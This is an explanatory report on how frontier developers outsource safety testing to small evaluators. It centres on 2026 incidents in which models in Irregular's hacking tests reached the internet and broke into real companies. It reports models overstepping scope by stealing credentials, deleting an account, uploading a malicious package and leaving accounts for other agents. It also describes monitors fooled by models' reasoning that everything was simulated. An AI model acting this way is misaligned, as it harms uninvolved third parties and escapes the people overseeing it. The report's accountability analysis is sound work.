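# Outsourced safety testing of frontier AI: contracts, disclosure and accountability of small external evaluators

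## How outside testing of AI models works and who does it

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Before one of these developers (also called labs) releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control. The developer brings in an external evaluator for part of this testing. An external evaluator is an outside organisation, which may be another company, a non-profit or a government institute.

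Many of the tests that external evaluators run are capability evaluations, which measure the most a model can do, often with its usual safeguards switched off. In cybersecurity, a common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the model must find secret information hidden in a simulated network. The test environment consists of the machines, network and software the model works in, and the rules on what it can reach. A run is one attempt by one model at one test. When the developer later releases the model, it publishes a system card that reports the model's tests and safeguards.

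Few people outside the industry paid attention to external testing of AI models until 2026, when models from four developers broke into real systems during tests by one evaluator, Irregular (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026).

### Why developers bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the reasons for outside testing. The Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, so this is the buyers' view. The paper describes three uses. In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own evaluations by re-running them, examining the method or reviewing the argument from results to conclusion. In robustness testing, the outsider tests the same safety claims by different methods of its choosing, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider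 provides extra expertise or staff for the developer's internal tests.

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that supplementation is less about judging safety claims than about building specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods. When a system card names an outside firm, readers cannot tell from the name which of these services the developer bought.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI similarly argues that outside tests guard against blind spots and self-confirmation, add evidence for release decisions and give the public some reason for trust. The company has invited outsiders to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Both OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum present outside testing as a supplement to internal testing, and the Forum says that few organisations can yet do it with the necessary rigour and security.

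### One test from start to finish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Irregular's test of the model is a good example because both companies published accounts of it, OpenAI in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Irregular in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

The developer starts by choosing a risk to measure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model crosses it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Irregular's job was to supply evidence on how close Astra came to that threshold.

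The developer then gives the evaluator a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the unreleased model, and sometimes also access to the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The access granted limits what the evaluator can conclude. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, could read Astra's chain of thought but not that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model that OpenAI uses as its main comparison. OpenAI reports that Apollo had to use the older GPT-5.5 instead for some measurements.

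Then the two sides agree on the safeguards and the scope, which covers the tests to run, the versions of the model to use, and whether the model may access the internet. They may not always document these terms well. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the old process left room for error.

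Developers lower safeguards for some tests because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. On one of OpenAI's own biology tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra scored 63% on the raw count and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning line is 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depended on how refusals were counted. The 90% is an upper bound, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong, and the cleaner solution is to test a version that does not refuse. For this purpose, developers make "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, and switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous output. Evaluators who test the safeguards themselves need them on. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, did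 both kinds of testing on Astra.

The drawback of this method is that a hacking test may run a very capable model with its safeguards turned off. Isolating the test environment is then far more important than in ordinary use.

In the kind of test at issue here, Irregular builds those walls. It takes attack patterns from the real world, simulates a whole environment around them and gives the model an objective. In one scenario the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at a production database: it has to survey the company's systems, find private keys, extract the data and avoid detection. Many such environments have no internet connection. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes necessary, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it loses realism. For Astra it used three sets of tests:

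- FrontierCyber, in which the model attacks current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw
- CyScenarioBench, made up of long operations with many stages
- Atomic Challenges, which are short tasks in network attack, vulnerability research and evasion

A typical engagement, according to Irregular, involves at least thousands of simulations, run on the model due for release, a baseline model for comparison and often others. A single simulation can last hundreds of turns. The usual turnaround is about 48 to 72 hours, though The Indian Express reports days or weeks, depending on the model and the type of test.

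Irregular does not explain why the timetable is so tight. The most likely reason is that a developer learns most from a test when the model is nearly finished, and by then the release is close. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions that represent what the public will get, and Apollo had a "near-final" Astra for three days. Because the window was so short and the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was under evaluation, Apollo did not consider a low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also ran out of time. It could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent, taking many steps with tools.

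Finally, the evaluator reports its results. Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular also began telling the parties responsible for the products about the previously unknown flaws that Astra had found.

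The developer then decides what the results mean and writes the system card. In Astra's card, Irregular's work fills a few paragraphs, alongside public and internal benchmarks and trials by OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's staff had watched Astra break into the stable release of a browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. Since the threshold concerns hardened systems, the deciding evidence seems to have come from inside the company. OpenAI's summary also leaves out a detail about Irregular's test. It lists browsers among the products in which the test found flaws, but Irregular explains that it had disabled the browser's content sandbox, a protective layer that an attacker would normally have to defeat as well.

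The model an evaluator tests may also differ from the one the company releases. In spring 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a safeguard problem in GPT-5.5 before launch, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the problem was fixed.

### Who controls the test environment

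Astra's system card and OpenAI's 2025 account between them contain three quite different arrangements, all of which go by the name of external testing.

**The evaluator runs the test on its own machines.** Irregular works this way. The developer decides which model to hand over and on what terms, and the evaluator controls the network, the targets and any route to the internet. The developer may have little means of checking that setup. OpenAI accordingly writes in its card that Irregular "reported" that it had worked in sandboxed environments without public internet access. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that buyers rely on infrastructure they often cannot inspect. Anthropic learned this when what it called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular left test machines open to the internet while its models had been told they were offline, as Martin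 reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026).

An evaluator can prevent a model from doing damage during a test by disconnecting it from real systems. UK AISI did this in one of its Astra tests, using other language models to make up the response to every command. Astra attacked open-source projects that were out of bounds, but could do no real damage. It also frequently considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted the flaws. UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. There is a trade-off between realism and containment, and nobody has found a setting that fully achieves both.

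**The developer runs a test that the evaluator supplied.** OpenAI put 322 virology questions from SecureBio to Astra on its own systems. In this arrangement, the developer controls the environment, the model settings and the scoring, while the evaluator controls only the questions. OpenAI reported a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio ran what appears to be the same test and got 57.8%, but it left refused questions out of the count. Neither result is wrong, but 63.1% and 57.8% measure different things. Running the test on the developer's systems keeps the model away from the evaluator's network, but this helps only to the extent that the developer's own network is secure. In a separate internal test, SC Media reports, OpenAI's models escaped from the company's sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

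**The evaluator reviews the developer's own results.** OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. OpenAI retrained the model itself to see how dangerous a malicious user might make it. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so outside reviewers instead spent several weeks reading transcripts and descriptions of the method and making recommendations. OpenAI changed its retraining procedure in response and published its reasons for declining some suggestions. The developer controls the test environment completely, and the reviewer has no access to it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes in implementation or faults that appear only while a test is running.

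In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four evaluators would work with "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the evaluators may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. OpenAI presumably keeps control of the machines, but the evaluators can see much more of what happens on them than under earlier arrangements.

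### The evaluators

Irregular is the best documented of the commercial firms, largely because of its trouble in 2026. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded it in 2023 and runs it from Tel Aviv. It measures how well models hack, then recommends safeguards against misuse. It has about 45 employees and has raised about $80 million from venture capital firms including Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to The Indian Express. Despite its small size, its clients include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

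Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, works differently. Gray Swan (2026) said in a press release that it draws on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and runs both private evaluations for labs and public ones. For Astra, it tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks on Astra succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had four private organisations try to break Astra's safeguards, but did not name them in its account of that work.

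The table lists the main evaluators of 2025 and 2026. Information marked "Not found" may still be public. OpenAI appears most often in the client column because its documents supply most of the entries, so the column may be incomplete and does not show market share.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Size | What it tests | Known clients or partners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Venture-funded company | About 45 staff | Hacking ability | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | The Indian Express; Constantin |
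| METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) | Not found | Not found | Long tasks done without human help; alignment and monitoring | OpenAI | OpenAI; ITPro |
| Apollo Research | Not found | Not found | Deception and sabotage | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Not found | Biological capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | Not found | Alignment, ease of monitoring, cyber safeguards | OpenAI and other developers | OpenAI; Transformer |
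| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government body | Not found | Pre-release tests; subjects not found | OpenAI and other developers | OpenAI; Transformer |
| Gray Swan | Company | Staff not found; 23,000 red-teamers in its community | Prompt injection, jailbreaks | OpenAI; other labs, unnamed | Gray Swan; OpenAI |
| Transluce | Not found | Not found | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI | ITPro |
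| Goodfire | Company | Not found | Models during training | OpenAI | ITPro |

### Evaluation and audit

Most of this work is not auditing, although people often call it that. In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. An evaluation measures a model. For example, Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges, but the test had no pass mark, and Irregular's task did not include checking whether OpenAI had followed its own safety policy.

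The Frontier Model Forum treats auditing as separate and excludes it, along with regulatory compliance, from its report. The closest thing to an audit that the report describes is the holistic review, in which outsiders examine the developer's whole argument, from test results to the claim that a model is safe to release. These reviewers can find a bad inference, but they lack the stated standard that an audit requires. The Forum acknowledges that technical standards for frontier capability evaluations do not exist yet. OpenAI's new agreements provide more of the non-public access that an audit needs, but the assignments ITPro describes are research questions, such as whether a model could covertly work against its developer.

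Accreditation, in which an authority formally recognizes an evaluator or auditor as competent and impartial, is still at an early stage in this field. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among what remains to be built. For now, a developer that wants to know whether an evaluator's test environment is properly sealed has to check for itself or take the evaluator's word.

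## What went wrong in Irregular's tests in 2026

From January 2026 at the latest, some of Irregular's test environments had a route to the internet that should have been closed. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed until late July. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies, one of which happened to have the same name as a real company. Anthropic and OpenAI had lowered their models' safeguards for these tests, and the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

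Most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a few, a model that could not reach its target or find the flag there searched elsewhere, came across real systems and broke into them. The models did not have to get past any barrier to get online, but in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which involved no outside evaluator, the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

### What the models did

Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which has published far more than the other three developers. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into real systems. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counted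 three incidents at three organisations. The models ran without the usual classifiers but with their safety training intact.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its task was to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of that company's users, read private data and deleted a user's account. Across the four runs, Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

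Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that programmers use to install Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get into the company's database. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware, which probably limited the harm.

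The third model, an unreleased research model, was still running when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its July search had missed. It happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its target offline, which made the task impossible. The model tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

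The other developers' accounts are much shorter. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 got internet access through the evaluator's misconfiguration and exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. Press reports that the model also altered that company's internal environment remain unconfirmed, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

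Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed a password at a company with the same name as its fictional target and used publicly posted credentials to enter two others, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Gemini found those credentials by searching the web for the company's name, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, so the shared name may have led it to all three companies. The Irish Times article wrongly attributes the Hugging Face breach to Irregular.

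Irregular confirms that models from several developers attacked the company with the shared name. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left behind. The tests therefore seem to have led to repeated break-ins at a little-known business that had never heard of them.

### The checks that neither side made

In its July report, Anthropic names several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and says that both it and its supplier missed some of them.

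Before the tests began, nobody checked every path by which a model might reach the internet. Irregular ran the machines and was in the best position to check, but Anthropic could have asked for proof. The configuration of the environment failed, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on that single layer of defence.

Irregular normally checks that a fictional company doesn't overlap with a real one, but the check missed the real domain, which was obscure. Checking only at the design stage isn't enough anyway, since anyone can register a matching domain later. Irregular now proposes to repeat the check before each run.

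The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so anyone monitoring them live would have had plenty of time to step in. Mythos 5 got online at about its 30th action and published the malicious package at around its 1,400th.

Irregular argues that hacking tests are hard to monitor because the logs are full of attacks and ordinary security tools flag nearly all of them. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. The argument is fair when it comes to judging a model's actions, but weaker when it comes to noticing that the model is online, because any successful connection to an outside address is a sign of trouble in a test that is supposed to be offline. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks the action and ends the task when a model unexpectedly gets internet access.

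The type of monitor also matters. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, which checks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour after the fact, on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says third-party evaluations were the biggest gap. As a result, the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

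Anthropic says that none of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular says that the instructions in the scenario with the shared name included the target's name and internal addresses. Both statements can be true, because giving a model the target's addresses does not put other systems off limits.

The prompts also wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, which gave the models a reason to treat a real website as a fake one. Anthropic now asks its partners to write an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment.

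A better prompt alone might not have achieved much. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the scope inserted, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A sentence at the start of a run of 1,900 actions might therefore have little effect by the end. In the UK AI Security Institute's own incident, the prompt did name systems that were out of scope, and models still went outside the permitted network.

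### Who should have checked the isolation

Anthropic and Irregular agree that the internet was reachable and shouldn't have been. They explain it differently, and Irregular's explanation has shifted over time.

| Account | What went wrong | Tests affected | Who should have checked, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to September | A misunderstanding with Irregular; a misconfiguration | Three different scenarios, plus a fourth challenge | Both companies |
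| Irregular's written account | Problems with internet access controls; human oversight in choosing the name | A single scenario | Irregular for the name; unclear for the network |
| Irregular's chief executive, November | Isolation controls set up wrongly, through human error and time pressure | "Specific tests" | Irregular |

Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests the two companies had different ideas about whether the tests would be online. This is plausible because Irregular runs some scenarios with controlled internet access. If so, each company should have confirmed the setup with the other, and Anthropic wrote a false statement into its prompts because it had not. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this is a policy for learning from failures, not an admission of sole fault.

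In its written account, Irregular attributes only the choice of company name to "human oversight". It says that internet access was "unintentionally made available" but doesn't explain who left it open or how. The shared name explains why models attacked that particular company, but it would have done no harm if the test environment had been sealed.

In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said more directly that there was "a misunderstanding due to an error" and that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg. If Irregular intended to seal these tests, the two companies agreed on the plan and both wrongly believed that Irregular had carried it out. This reading puts the duty to check mainly on Irregular, and it fits the accounts of OpenAI and Meta, which both blame a misconfiguration. Google also thinks the testing process needed fixing.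 TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Google had worked with Irregular on changes to the process.

Lahav mentions time pressure, and a single run can take up a large part of the two or three days Irregular usually has. If that pace was set by the developers' release schedules, the developers helped create the conditions in which someone skipped a check.

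Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts differ on how many scenarios were involved, and therefore on how much was broken. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". This fits the cases with the shared name, including OpenAI's, one of Google's and the four Opus 4.7 runs, but not the rest of Anthropic's account, in which each incident came from a different challenge.

The models also got online in different ways. Opus 4.7's machine had a direct connection. Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task. The research model went through its target machines, which were themselves online, and the early Opus 4.6 had used the same route in January. A single wrong setting could conceivably have opened all these routes, but if so, it affected more than one scenario. Irregular may be using "issue" to mean the open network in general. In that case, it could be right that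 the later disclosures concern one underlying issue, while its claim about a single scenario is wrong.

Lahav also said that the fix was "very straightforward" and happened on "the same day where everything happened". He must mean the day someone discovered the fault, because the known incidents go back to January. The fault took a day to fix but went unnoticed for half a year, which suggests inadequate checking more than difficult engineering.

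The companies have not published enough for an outsider to determine who was responsible. That would require records of how Irregular configured each environment and when the configuration changed, and anything the companies wrote to each other beforehand about internet access. Irregular has released few technical details, and the contracts that might assign responsibility are not public. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate all four incidents and given it access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. Anthropic does not mention access to Irregular's configuration records, and without them METR may learn much more about the models than about the open network.

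### A supplier's error or a warning about the models

Constantin argues for the first reading, saying that one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers, and that the story would be about what models can do if four developers had independently lost control of four models. Irregular goes further, saying the incident with the shared name reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site lacked basic security and most frontier models could have broken in.

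This view has considerable merit. The models had been told to hack something and had read that they were offline. Hacking tests often contain realistic companies, so a realistic website did not prove that the model had left the exercise. In July, Anthropic itself called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. It still believes that none of them would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

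Irregular's argument about weak security only covers capability, though. It is unremarkable in 2026 that a model can get into a poorly protected website, but this doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the website belonged to a real company. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its July claim that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It said that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues the task even when this could do harm.

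The new assessment is based largely on replays, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it was given and recorded whether it behaved differently.

In replays with Opus 4.7, the researchers first inserted a domain registration record showing that the target was a long-established business. The model acted against the target in about 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the site forbidding unauthorised access cut this to about 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but acted as though it had permission. It almost never raised the question of permission unprompted, but when the researchers asked who had given it, the model answered every time that nobody had.

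The results for Mythos 5 are worse. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading the package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

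When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Its original decision to stop, which had looked like the encouraging part of the July report, is therefore less reassuring. The model might still have stopped later in the other attempts, but Anthropic does not know how likely that was.

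In its defence, Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases. It denies that the model acted against its training and says its safety checks worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Three stops are better evidence than one that Gemini stops reliably, but Google has not published replays or transcripts that would show whether it does. In each case, the model had already used guessed or found credentials to get into a real company's systems.

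Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in its experiments. It relied on other AI models to classify most of the results. The replays began partway through an attack, so a model may have just continued what was already in its transcript. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. However, the program running that simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

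Even with these reservations, the supplier's error explains how the models reached real companies but not what they did there. Three of Anthropic's models all had open internet access but behaved differently. One repeatedly tried to abandon its task, another stopped when it recognised a real company, and a third recognised one and went on to delete a user's account. In the UK institute's tests, where staff had opened the internet on purpose, models from Anthropic and OpenAI still acted outside the scope. Too little evidence has been published to say whether the OpenAI, Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests share the faults that Anthropic found in its own.

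It is less certain how much this matters outside hacking tests. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. But in simulated programming tasks that Claude could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

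Anthropic thinks one of its own training decisions made Mythos 5 worse. It had prepared exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and employees preferred the version without them. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. Irregular had no part in the decision, and repairing its network would not have corrected the mistake.

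## Why reliance on few evaluators makes failures shared

Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real systems because of a fault at Irregular, a company all four had hired. The four compete and guard their unreleased models closely, but Irregular was a shared point of failure, a single supplier whose fault affects every client that relies on it.

A shared evaluator can expose its clients to a defective environment, a misleading result or a sudden loss of testing capacity. Distinguishing these failures is useful because a remedy for one can make another worse.

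### How one fault reaches every client

An evaluator can build one test environment and use it for many customers, so any mistake in it reaches all of them. OpenAI reported in August that when Irregular told it about the open network, Irregular also mentioned related incidents at other labs involving the same testing environment. A shared environment can also concentrate the harm on one victim, since every client's model may go after the same wrong target.

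The damage from a flawed test is harder to see. If a challenge is impossible because its target machine is down, every model fails it, and every developer may conclude that its model is less dangerous than it is and release it with safeguards that are too weak. A test can also overstate a model's abilities if the model is supposed to work offline but can search the web, so Irregular's open network might have distorted some results as well as harming outsiders.

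Developers would struggle to notice such an error because they have no reliable figure to compare the result with. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. If four evaluators used different methods, a disagreement between their results would at least warn developers of a possible error.

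This second route rests more on reasoning than on cases. A partial parallel is the 2025 dispute over LM Arena, a platform that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Researchers from Cohere and several universities claimed that it let large developers test many versions privately and withdraw weak scores, according to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. LM Arena denied unfair treatment and said the paper contained factual errors. The alleged distortion favoured some developers over others, whereas a shared error would mislead everyone in the same direction. But it too came from one platform that the whole industry used.

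The loss of capacity is better documented. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Its internal tests resumed after a brief pause. External tests of unreleased models remained suspended for longer while Anthropic drew up practices for its outside testers, but they had resumed by 31 August. The external tests were therefore halted for up to 39 days, whereas Irregular usually delivers results in two or three days.

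Anthropic made that decision as a client, and it applied to every outside cyber evaluator, including any whose environments were sound. Irregular also paused the affected evaluations, so none of its customers could use them. On 28 July, UK AISI stopped a set of hacking tests and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). If a developer had needed a replacement for Irregular that week, the government's testers would have been dealing with their own incident.

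### Rarer but simultaneous

In a simple example, four developers each face a 10% chance that their evaluator has a defect that affects them. If each has its own evaluator and the defects are independent, the chance that all four are affected is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, and the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If all four share one evaluator, both chances are 10%.

| Developers affected | Four evaluators, one client each | Two evaluators, two clients each | One shared evaluator |
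|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.61% | 81% | 90% |
| One | 29.16% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 4.86% | 18% | 0% |
| Three | 0.36% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| Expected number | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The expected number of affected developers is 0.4 in every column. Sharing evaluators makes failures less frequent, but each failure affects several developers at once. In this example, sharing makes a failure that affects all four developers a thousand times more likely.

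Whether shared failures are worse than separate ones depends on how the harm adds up. If four simultaneous failures do exactly four times the harm of one, sharing doesn't change the average harm. For release decisions and testing capacity, though, the fourth failure probably does more harm than the first. When one developer has a problem, the other three still have working tests and some unaffected results for comparison, but these are lost when all four have the same problem.

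Hiring separate evaluators also helps less than the example suggests unless they work differently. Real evaluators are not fully independent, since they may use the same sandbox software, copy the same public challenges or have the same habits. UK AISI and Irregular are unrelated organisations, yet at both, models attacked outsiders without a live monitor stepping in. Suppose that a fifth of the 10% risk comes from causes that affect all four evaluators at once. The chance that all four developers are affected then rises from 0.01% to about 2%, while the chance that at least one is affected falls only from 34% to 30%.

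The 10% risk is also unlikely to be the same in both arrangements. A specialist with four large clients may have more practice than four newcomers, and if that halved the risk, the expected number of affected developers would fall to 0.2. The number could instead rise if the specialist's staff had to rush to meet four release schedules.

### Why rare faults appear at scale

Evaluators run a great many advanced simulations, so even Irregular's figure of fewer than one incident in 10,000 can leave a substantial chance of at least one. If each run independently has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that nothing goes wrong in N runs is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

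In Anthropic's July review, Claude broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in is 4% in 1,000 runs, about 35% in 10,000 and about 99% in 100,000. An Irregular engagement involves thousands of simulations or more, so a few engagements are enough to reach 10,000 runs.

However, the rate of 1 in 23,500 is only a rough guide. Anthropic later found a seventh run outside the transcripts it had searched in July, so both counts, six and 141,006, were incomplete. The rate also varied widely between tests. Four of the six break-ins came from the scenario whose fictional company had a real namesake, so the rate for that scenario was probably much higher. Anthropic's July report does not give the number of times it ran that scenario. If the number were 1,000, the rate would be 1 in 250, and another 1,000 runs would have a 98%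 chance of producing at least one break-in.

The rate was higher in UK AISI's test, which was run under different conditions. UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access, and some of its prompts wrongly led them to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules. Models took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. At that rate, at least one incident is more likely than not within nine runs. The rate also varied by model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

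The formula's other weakness is that it assumes independent runs. One incident can make the next more likely, even across developers. At UK AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had exposed.

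In Anthropic's data, the four runs against the same company had a common cause. Counting them as one event gives three events in 141,006 runs and lowers the chance of at least one event in 10,000 runs from 35% to about 19%. Failures with a common cause happen on fewer occasions but in clusters, and the same applies to failures among developers that share an evaluator.

### Why there are so few evaluators

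Good hacking tests require scarce skills and expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports that larger tests are using more and more computing power. A small newcomer has to pay much of these costs before it has a client.

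Developers also have to trust an evaluator with an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards off. Each additional evaluator adds to the risk that the model, or information about what it can do, will leak. Developers provide access voluntarily, so an evaluator with a good method but no relationship with them may have nothing to test.

Short testing periods favour evaluators already in the market. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model rather than the weeks they used to get. In that time, a new evaluator would have to agree on terms, pass the developer's security checks and get its software working. An evaluator that tested the previous model has already done all this and has earlier results to compare with the new ones. This gives the developer a good reason to use it again, and each repeat test adds to its advantage over newcomers.

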